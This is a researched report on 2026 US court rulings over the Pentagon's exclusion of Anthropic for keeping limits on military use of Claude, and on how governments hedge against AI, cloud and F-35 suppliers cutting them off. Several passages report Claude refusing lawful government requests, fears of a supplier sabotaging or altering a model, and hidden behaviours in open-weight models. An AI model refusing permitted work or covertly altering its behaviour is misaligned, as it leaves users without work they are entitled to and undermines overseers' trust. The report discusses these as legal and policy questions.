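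## What have American courts decided about limits on military use of Claude?

Two federal courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic from defence work after the company insisted on keeping two limits on military use of Claude. In August 2026 a trial judge in San Francisco held that the government had broken the law and punished Anthropic for its public statements. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a very similar exclusion under a different statute. Both courts were deciding whether a supplier that insists on such limits counts as a danger to national security. Neither ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits.

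### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute is in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made this a general policy. In a section of a memo headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

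Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

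Anthropic's terms for military users had always contained these two bans. While the bans were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because a government does not normally force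 a company to supply something it considers too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

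On 3 March, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two statutes that let officials bar a supplier to protect government computer systems from interference. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is available to federal agencies generally. The Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March. According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), the company did not receive a further document setting out the section 4713 determination until 19 March.

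Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, review an exclusion under section 4713. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

On 26 March Lin suspended the orders and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, which stayed in force. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

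### Could Anthropic stop Claude in the middle of an operation?

The Pentagon gave its written reasons in a four-page memo that Michael dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change its behaviour during a war, if it felt the military had crossed the company's limits. He described the model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also thought Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

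Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and the head of its government business, who said the company cannot access a model once the military has it. The Pentagon offered no evidence to the contrary. By the summer, the Pentagon was telling Lin that Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that it instead feared a subverted new version.

Lin saw no emergency because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. The government did not claim that its audit of the existing Claude models had found anything malicious, and it conceded that Claude is inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its case against Anthropic in particular was essentially that it no longer trusted the company.

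### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She did so without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered.

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the law described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Lin concluded that Congress meant covert acts, and that a supplier that openly argues over a contract term is not an adversary, however stubborn it is.

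The government replied that Anthropic's "hostile public statements" and an executive's question about Claude's use in an operation suggested that the company might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found nothing to support that inference. The private negotiations had been polite for months.

Hegseth also had to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that there were none, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any alternatives. An obvious one was to stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement, which Anthropic had offered to make easier. The government argued in court that this would not have kept Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that the ordinary rules already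 restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Anthropic's constitutional claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without that speech.

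Lin relied largely on what the officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo among the reasons the risk had grown. The government said it would have excluded a company that refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this mainly because the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years without calling them a risk. The Pentagon had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the clause on 27 February would not have removed the supposed danger.

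The Pentagon's conduct didn't suggest much fear of sabotage either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The email alone would prove little, because a government might keep bargaining with a supplier it distrusts. It is harder to explain why an intelligence agency would start using a new model from a suspected saboteur.

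Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have let the company Hesai respond before putting it on a list of Chinese military companies. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude.

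The government's lawyers did not defend Hegseth's ban on all dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, and conceded that no statute supported it. They had told Lin in the spring that the section 3252 designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. The law firm Wiley's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, says that a contractor could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Under a general licence, it could even use Claude to write software for a national security system.

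Before the government gave those assurances, many companies would have been unwise to rely on them. Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

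Lin decided to set the designation aside and forbid agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, criticised Lin's decision the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." Thayer describes the Pentagon's problem fairly, but ordinary procurement law would have let it buy from another supplier, an option Lin's decision left open.

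### The Washington ruling

The government told the D.C. Circuit that Lin's decision should not affect the case there, because the two exclusions were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

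Section 4713 defines supply chain risk more broadly than section 3252. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the section 4713 definition as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The manipulation must be one that would surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how the product works.

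Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so the law should require ill intent. The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes the majority's reasoning. The judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, neither of which implies a bad motive. They wrote that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

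The majority then considered how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains it to follow a written set of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He added that a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

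On this view it hardly matters that Anthropic can't access a model once the military has it, because the company shapes the model's behaviour before delivery. A model trained to respect privacy could refuse a surveillance task that the law permits, even if its maker had signed an "any lawful use" clause. The judges had raised this concern at the May hearing. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

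Unpredictability is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded in the San Francisco case that other models are just as opaque. The majority argues more persuasively that a customer may reasonably worry about a supplier that openly wants its model to refuse certain lawful work. But section 4713 also requires the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and an ordinary decision not to buy would have addressed much of that worry.

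The court rejected both constitutional claims. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department thought essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but the Secretary may delay this when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority held that it was enough to notify Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and then let it contest the decision. According to the court docket, Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration in early June, about three months after the exclusion.

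### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had written section 4713 for "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She used the majority's interpretive methods and also considered the law's legislative history, but reached the opposite conclusion. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

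The words around "manipulate" support her reading. Sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions are both hostile acts, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to similar acts. The majority can answer that Congress applied "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and that "any person" is a very broad phrase.

Henderson also pointed out that under the majority's reading, in which motive doesn't matter, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on how its product works is certain to "manipulate" that product, and the Pentagon may exclude it whenever it finds the limit unreasonable. Ordinary software suppliers enforce such limits all the time. An expired licence key, for example, openly blocks a customer from using a program, as the contract provides.

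### How far the two courts really disagree

| Issue | San Francisco, section 3252 | Washington, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final words of the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Where the risk lies | Anthropic cannot reach a model after delivery | Anthropic trains restrictions into the model before delivery |
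| Past refusals | A public model refused some requests, and Anthropic fixed the problem | Proof that restrictions have blocked government work |
| Question about an operation | One remark, with no attempt to stop the use | A dispute that left the Pentagon unsure of Claude |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the exclusion | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
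| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The courts disagreed in large part because the statutes are worded differently. Lin could hardly have ignored the word "adversary", which the D.C. Circuit did not have to address. If Hegseth had used only section 4713, the San Francisco court could not have reviewed his designation.

The statutes can't explain why the courts read the same events differently. Claude's best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov, the military's version. Lin treated them as a problem that Anthropic had fixed in a public model. Her reading is better on the question of whether Claude Gov would fail soldiers, but the majority is right that Anthropic's restrictions had blocked government work.

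The operation is harder to assess. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive's question was about ethics or Claude's abilities. Katsas called it a dispute over what the contract prohibited. Anthropic took no step to stop the use.

The courts also disagreed about the contract. Lin treated the two bans as purely contractual. The majority cited built-in restrictions other than the bans in dispute, such as the refusal to help make chemical weapons, and inferred that a company which builds in some restrictions might build in others. That is a reasonable prediction about a future model, though the Pentagon could reject a model that refused its work.

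The two rulings come close to directly conflicting on the First Amendment, since both courts were explaining Hegseth's actions on the same day. But they can be partly reconciled. Lin was also judging Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, and a contract refusal does not explain either one well. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. It also gave the department more deference because the case involved national security, whereas Lin found that Hegseth's official reasons looked like a pretext.

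### A contract limit or a built-in one?

Under Lin's reading of section 3252, a supplier can probably use either kind of limit safely if it discloses the limit. She understood the section as a law against covert interference. A refusal that the supplier announces and the customer can find in testing is very different from that, though a hidden limit would be much closer to what the law forbids.

Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a built-in limit is riskier than a contractual one. The majority took the statute to cover a supplier that controls how its product works and declines to allow some uses, as a developer does when it trains a model to refuse requests. A contractual ban alone doesn't control how the product works. But Anthropic lost even though the limits on Claude Gov were only contractual, because the majority looked at what the company trains into its models generally. Every major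 AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a developer can't fully escape this reasoning by keeping its military limits in the contract.

OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and it kept control of the filters that can block the military's requests. Read literally, the majority's definition fits those filters better than it fits Anthropic's contract terms. The Pentagon accepted the filters, however, and section 4713 permits exclusion without requiring it. A supplier with built-in limits therefore relies on the department's agreement to them. Getting that agreement in writing would be sensible, though a later Secretary could still decide that the same filters had become a risk.

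Anthropic's public criticism gave Lin much of her evidence of retaliation, but it did not help the company in Washington. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more cautious about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If so, outsiders will learn less about which limits suppliers asked for and gave up. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

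### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings.

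Legal commentators have given the petition some support. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind support the opposite reading. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are thin evidence for a prediction. The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

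The government's appeal in California concerns Lin's temporary March order. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. A government win in the California appeal would not by itself overturn Lin's August decision, which rests on a fuller record.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under section 4713 unless the D.C. Circuit changes its position, even though Lin has struck down the other designation. Her ruling still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies from Trump's order, and it protects contractors that use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

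## How do governments respond to suppliers who can cut them off?

Most governments that worry about a supplier cutting them off have kept buying from it. Replacing a fighter jet or a cloud provider is expensive, so they usually look for cheaper protection first. The value of that protection depends on who might cut them off, because a contract term that binds a company does not protect against an order from that company's government.

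| Response | Helps if the supplier decides to cut off | Helps if the supplier's government orders it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term against suspension or refusal | Yes, if the customer can enforce it | No | Some suppliers may decline the sale |
| Testing | Only by revealing changes to the product | No | Skilled staff |
| Several suppliers | Yes | Only if they answer to different governments | Keeping each one ready to use |
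| A local copy | Yes | Yes, for the version already held | Computers, staff and an ageing product |
| Buying elsewhere | Yes | Yes, unless the new product has parts from the same country | New equipment, sometimes worse |
| Building at home | Yes | Yes, apart from foreign parts | The most money and time |

### Forbidding refusals by contract

The General Services Administration's standard terms already bar software suppliers from suspending an American agency's service. On 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, GSA proposed stricter terms for AI. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the clause, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of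 the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms.

The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. An agency could therefore have demanded that a supplier turn off a classifier that blocked surveillance requests, but it would have had to accept a model whose training led it to decline them. A supplier determined to keep a limit would have had a reason to train it into the model, where mistaken refusals take the longest to correct.

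The draft would also have made it harder for a supplier to detect misuse. It allowed the supplier's staff to read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, as defined in a federal information security law. Checking whether an agency had broken a usage policy probably would not have counted as either. GSA kept limits on human access in its next draft.

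GSA's revised draft, published on 17 June, dropped the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The new licence covered only the purposes defined in each contract and the features the supplier sold commercially. The firm had identified the two dropped terms as among the biggest practical problems for contractors whose AI products have built-in safeguards, and it credits GSA with responding to industry criticism.

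GSA announced the final version of its AI contract clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its buying rules for a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes GSA made after the summer's comments, and the list does not include restoring the ban on refusals. The clause still overrides any conflicting supplier policy, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A supplier's ordinary usage policy probably still applies where it does not conflict with the clause or the contract. An agency that wants broader rights can still negotiate its own "any lawful use" clause, as the Pentagon does.

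Some observers think officials could still pressure suppliers. The final clause requires reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and it lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, said this leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to force a vendor to comply, though much less than earlier drafts did (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

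Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic again despite its limits on use. In February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but the San Francisco court blocked that order. In October GSA expanded its agreement with the company, giving federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

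American agencies can impose terms like these because they buy so much and American law governs the contract. A foreign ministry could ask an American supplier for the same promise not to suspend service, but the supplier would have to break it if the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June.

Such a ministry might gain more from the March draft's routine provisions. One required suppliers to let agencies export all their data in open formats, which would have spared Nayara Energy the loss of its files when Microsoft closed its accounts. Another called for reasonable efforts to give agencies thirty days with a new major version of a model before withdrawing the old one. That overlap suits a planned replacement, but in June Anthropic had only a few hours to withdraw two models and had no successor to offer.

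### Testing the product

The final GSA clause lets the government run automated tests on a model and suspend its use of the model "at any time." The June draft had tied suspension to performance problems that the supplier had not fixed. Suppliers must also report, within seven days, changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or performance. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the order's value.

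The earlier drafts let the government keep its test questions secret, though the June draft made an exception when the government cited bias as its reason for acting against a supplier. Suppliers can't tune their models to pass questions they don't know.

Testing helps with the Pentagon's fear that a new version of Claude might behave differently from the old one. It does little about a cut-off, because testing a model can't show whether the supplier will close the account. F-35 buyers have less protection even against unwanted changes, because the United States bars them from running independent tests outside its mainland.

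### Several suppliers at once

Until the spring of 2026, Claude was the only AI tool the Pentagon allowed on classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, in addition to its deal with Google. One of its stated aims was to avoid "AI vendor lock".

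Having seven suppliers gives the Pentagon a strong bargaining position, because each company knows that officials can move its work to another supplier if it insists on a limit. Google's agreement to give up any veto over lawful operational decisions shows how much a supplier may concede when it has competitors.

A government with a second supplier under contract may still need time to switch. Staff have to test the second model on their own tasks, and software they built around one model may work worse with another. Trump's February order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude.

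All seven companies are American, which suits the Pentagon. A European ministry that signed the same seven contracts would be protected if one company changed its mind, but not if the US government intervened, because the Commerce Secretary could send restrictions to all seven on the same day. The companies also depend on one another, because Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers that run other companies' models, and Nvidia makes many of the chips in those servers.

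### F-35 orders since March 2025

Governments have done much less to move away from the F-35 than they said they might in March 2025, after the United States paused its support for Ukraine. At the time, it looked as if several allies might abandon the aircraft, and Neuman (2025), reporting for NPR, described doubts about planned purchases in Portugal, Canada and Germany.

| Country | Plan before March 2025 | Action since |
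|---|---|---|
| Spain | Considering up to 50; none ordered | Dropped the idea in August 2025 |
| Portugal | Considering it to replace 28 F-16s; none ordered | Defence minister voiced doubts in March 2025 |
| Canada | 88 | Put the order under review; has committed to at least 16 and received two |
| Switzerland | 36 | Decided in December 2025 to buy fewer, because the price had risen |
| Denmark | 27 | Decided in October 2025 to buy 16 more |

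Spain made the clearest break with the F-35, though it had no order to cancel. Jennings reports in *Spain withdraws earlier stated interest in F-35* that the Spanish defence ministry confirmed on 6 August 2025 that it was no longer interested in the jet. Spain had earmarked €6.25 billion for new fighters in its 2023 budget, SpaceWar reports. The money will now go to the Eurofighter, which Spain builds with Britain, Germany and Italy, and later to the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter it is developing with France and Germany.

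Spain ruled out the F-35 because it wanted to invest in European industry, according to an El País report relayed in Breaking Defense's *Spain rules out F-35 order, prioritizes Eurofighter and FCAS*. Officials did not cite fear of a kill switch. University of Navarra's *Spain rules out buying the F-35* describes the aim as strategic autonomy, which could include avoiding American control but also covers jobs and technology. Spain had also quarrelled with Trump over military spending that summer.

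The Spanish navy will probably lose the most. Its ship Juan Carlos I carries Harrier jets, which can take off from a short deck and are due to retire around 2030. In 2021, an executive at Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said it was the only real option to replace them. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but no other Western company offers a new jet of that kind. Without a replacement, the ship would carry only helicopters.

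The air force's replacement fighter is also uncertain. FCAS is not due until 2040, and its main French and German-based partners, Dassault and Airbus, have argued for years over who leads it. In June 2026 Airbus, the Spanish company Indra and others offered to help Spain develop an alternative, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Indra, others offer Spain alternative to FCAS fighter jet project*. Spain has 45 more Eurofighters on order to fill the gap, but they lack the F-35's stealth.

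Canada has more at stake because it had already agreed to buy. Mark Carney ordered a review of its purchase of 88 F-35s soon after he became prime minister in March 2025, amid Trump's tariffs and talk of annexing Canada. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026) reports that the review should have ended a year ago and that Canada may instead buy a mixed fleet that includes the Swedish Gripen. It also notes that Trump had mused about selling allies jets with limited capabilities so that America's would stay superior.

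Canada is still spending on the F-35 while it reviews the purchase. On 7 October 2026 the defence minister, David McGuinty, announced $4 billion for the air force's move to the jet, Cosh (2026) reports in *David McGuinty Announces $4 Billion For F-35 Transition Project*. The first two jets arrived later that month. The government has committed to at least 16 and ordered spare parts, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026), and McGuinty said the review would take as long as necessary.

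Saab, which makes the Gripen, is using the delay to promote the jet and has chosen Canadian companies to help build it if Canada picks it, according to Defense News' *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* (2026). Industry sources told Charron (*Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens*, 2026) that Canada might end up with more than 88 aircraft. A mixed fleet would give Canada jets to fly if American parts stopped coming, but would require two sets of spare parts, simulators and mechanics.

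A country that bought the Gripen instead of the F-35 would still depend on the United States, because the current Gripen has an American engine that needs American parts and cannot be exported without Washington's permission. But the Gripen might be the safer choice in a dispute, since a country can stockpile engine parts more easily than it can replace the F-35's mission data.

Denmark decided to enlarge its F-35 fleet from 27 to 43 in the same year that Trump was demanding Greenland, a Danish territory. It evidently judged that its need for the jet against Russia outweighed the risk of losing American support. The Netherlands also needs the jet. It retired its last F-16s in 2024, so giving up the F-35 would leave it with no fighters until a replacement arrived.

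The features that create the dependence also attract buyers. Allies who fly the same jet can share spare parts and train together, and Neuman quotes the aerospace consultant Richard Aboulafia calling it a really good plane. Aboulafia thinks the kill-switch rumour shows a lack of trust even if it is a myth, and he suggests that some buyers worry about both a cut-off and giving money to the United States. If a government drops an order to avoid giving the United States money, we learn little from that about how seriously it takes the risk of a cut-off.

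### Office software and cloud services

The International Criminal Court has gone further than most governments. Its prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account, and in October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office programs at about 1,800 workplaces. The replacement is openDesk, a set of open-source programs from Zendis, a company that the German government owns.

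The court has replaced an American supplier with one that belongs to the German state, but it is harder to cut off because openDesk is open source. If Germany withdraws its help, the court is allowed to keep running the software and can hire anyone to maintain it, which Microsoft's customers can't do. The court would still depend on whoever runs its servers, and its staff have to give up programs they know.

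The European Commission wants sovereignty to count in public purchasing. In October 2025 it invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions over six years. It scored bidders on eight measures of sovereignty, including which laws they are subject to and where their supplies come from. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would go further by setting sovereignty requirements for cloud companies that sell to public bodies generally, according to Covington. The effect on American providers would depend on how strictly the final text treats foreign ownership.

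A European cloud would protect a ministry's files and email from an American order, but it would not secure access to an American model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June, every cloud platform that resold the model lost it, and a European reseller would have lost it too.

In Britain, the June shut-off led to more calls for change than actual change. Six days after the order, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported worries about the country's reliance on American technology.

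### Open-weight models as a hedge

A government can avoid most of these problems by running a model on its own computers. Several developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the strongest such models are Chinese. Nick Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, thinks Europeans may find them irresistible. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable to American models and much cheaper to run.

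The best Chinese models still trail the strongest American ones by some months, but the gap hardly matters for many government tasks. When Anthropic repeated the test that led to the June order, Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable.

A user who downloads a model and runs it on their own servers is unusually well protected against a cut-off. If a European ministry ran Qwen this way, Beijing couldn't take back the weights or read what the ministry asked the model. It could only stop Chinese companies from publishing the next version. On this one point, the ministry would be less exposed to China than it is to the United States when it rents Claude.

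A model might also give the ministry slanted answers on subjects that matter to the Chinese government, or contain a hidden behaviour that testing misses. Reiners points out that Europe has only recently begun to treat Chinese technology as a security problem, and that France and Germany now want a trade tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods. A government could reasonably use such a model to summarise public documents but not to write software for a power grid.

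The U.S. General Services Administration's March draft banned foreign AI outright, including foreign components. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause does not require contractors to pass its rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Models with only their weights public get no such exception. The distinction makes sense because weights alone let a customer run a model but reveal little about how its maker trained it.

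A cheaper hedge is to rent a better model while keeping an open-weight one installed and tested. If the supplier cut off access, staff would switch to the weaker model and keep working. The government would still have to pay for computers that sit partly idle, and the hedge would fail if nobody had practised the switch.

### Is the fear overblown?

Reiners describes the June order as a knee-jerk response to a reported jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce Europe would find a way to do it without shutting off its own most profitable companies. The administration seems to understand the commercial danger. In 2025 it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, reasoning that tighter controls would hand the market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

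Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, has dismissed Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive, and his blog post on the subject treats digital sovereignty as a trap. Europe would spend a great deal to copy what it can already buy, and might get something worse. But Helberg's argument is less persuasive because his own government insists on the same thing. GSA's June draft told contractors to maximise their use of models under American jurisdiction and control. Reiners adds that Helberg did not address why Europeans want alternatives.

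European advocates of sovereignty respond that dependence invites pressure even if no supplier ever cuts off service. Their best example is the International Criminal Court. If reports of Microsoft's warning are right, the court disconnected its own prosecutor because it was threatened with losing the whole service. A supplier's government can benefit from this kind of threat without suffering the commercial harm that Reiners describes.

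The two sides are partly answering different questions. Reiners is probably right that Washington is unlikely to switch off Europe's AI on purpose, but a ministry preparing for emergencies has to plan for accidental cut-offs, like the one in June, as well as hostile ones.

Reiners proposes that Washington guarantee access, which the European Union has already requested. In late June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies. France had blocked the decision at first, but relented after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced chips and AI models, but he did not get even an informal one.

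Leaders had also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme at the G7 summit that month. Two weeks after the summit, Commerce lifted the order on Fable and Mythos, though it kept the right to reimpose restrictions. Reiners therefore overstates the case in writing that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the summit.

Even a formal guarantee might be weak. In arms sales, Washington usually offers a promise that it can suspend in "unusual and compelling circumstances". An exemption for allies in the export rules would be firmer than a statement at a summit, but officials could amend the rules, and the Commerce Department has been willing to act through private letters that take effect immediately. A guarantee of notice might be easier to get and more useful. Thirty days' notice would give a ministry time to move its work to another model, while still letting Washington act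 against a real danger. Officials would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and they saw the June order as an emergency measure.

### Does replacing the supplier remove the dependence?

Changing suppliers often moves the dependence to another part of the product. A ministry that switches from a rented American model to a downloaded one no longer needs the developer's permission, but it probably runs the model on American chips. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Unless Europe designs competitive chips of its own, most of these will have to come from American companies, and Viola failed to secure access to advanced chips, among other things.

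This is still an improvement, because a chip already in a European data centre keeps working if Washington bans new sales, as a missile in a buyer's stockpile does, and the owner would have years to respond. That would change if American law ever required chips to check for a valid licence before starting. The chip bill now before Congress would require a way to detect diversion but not a licence check.

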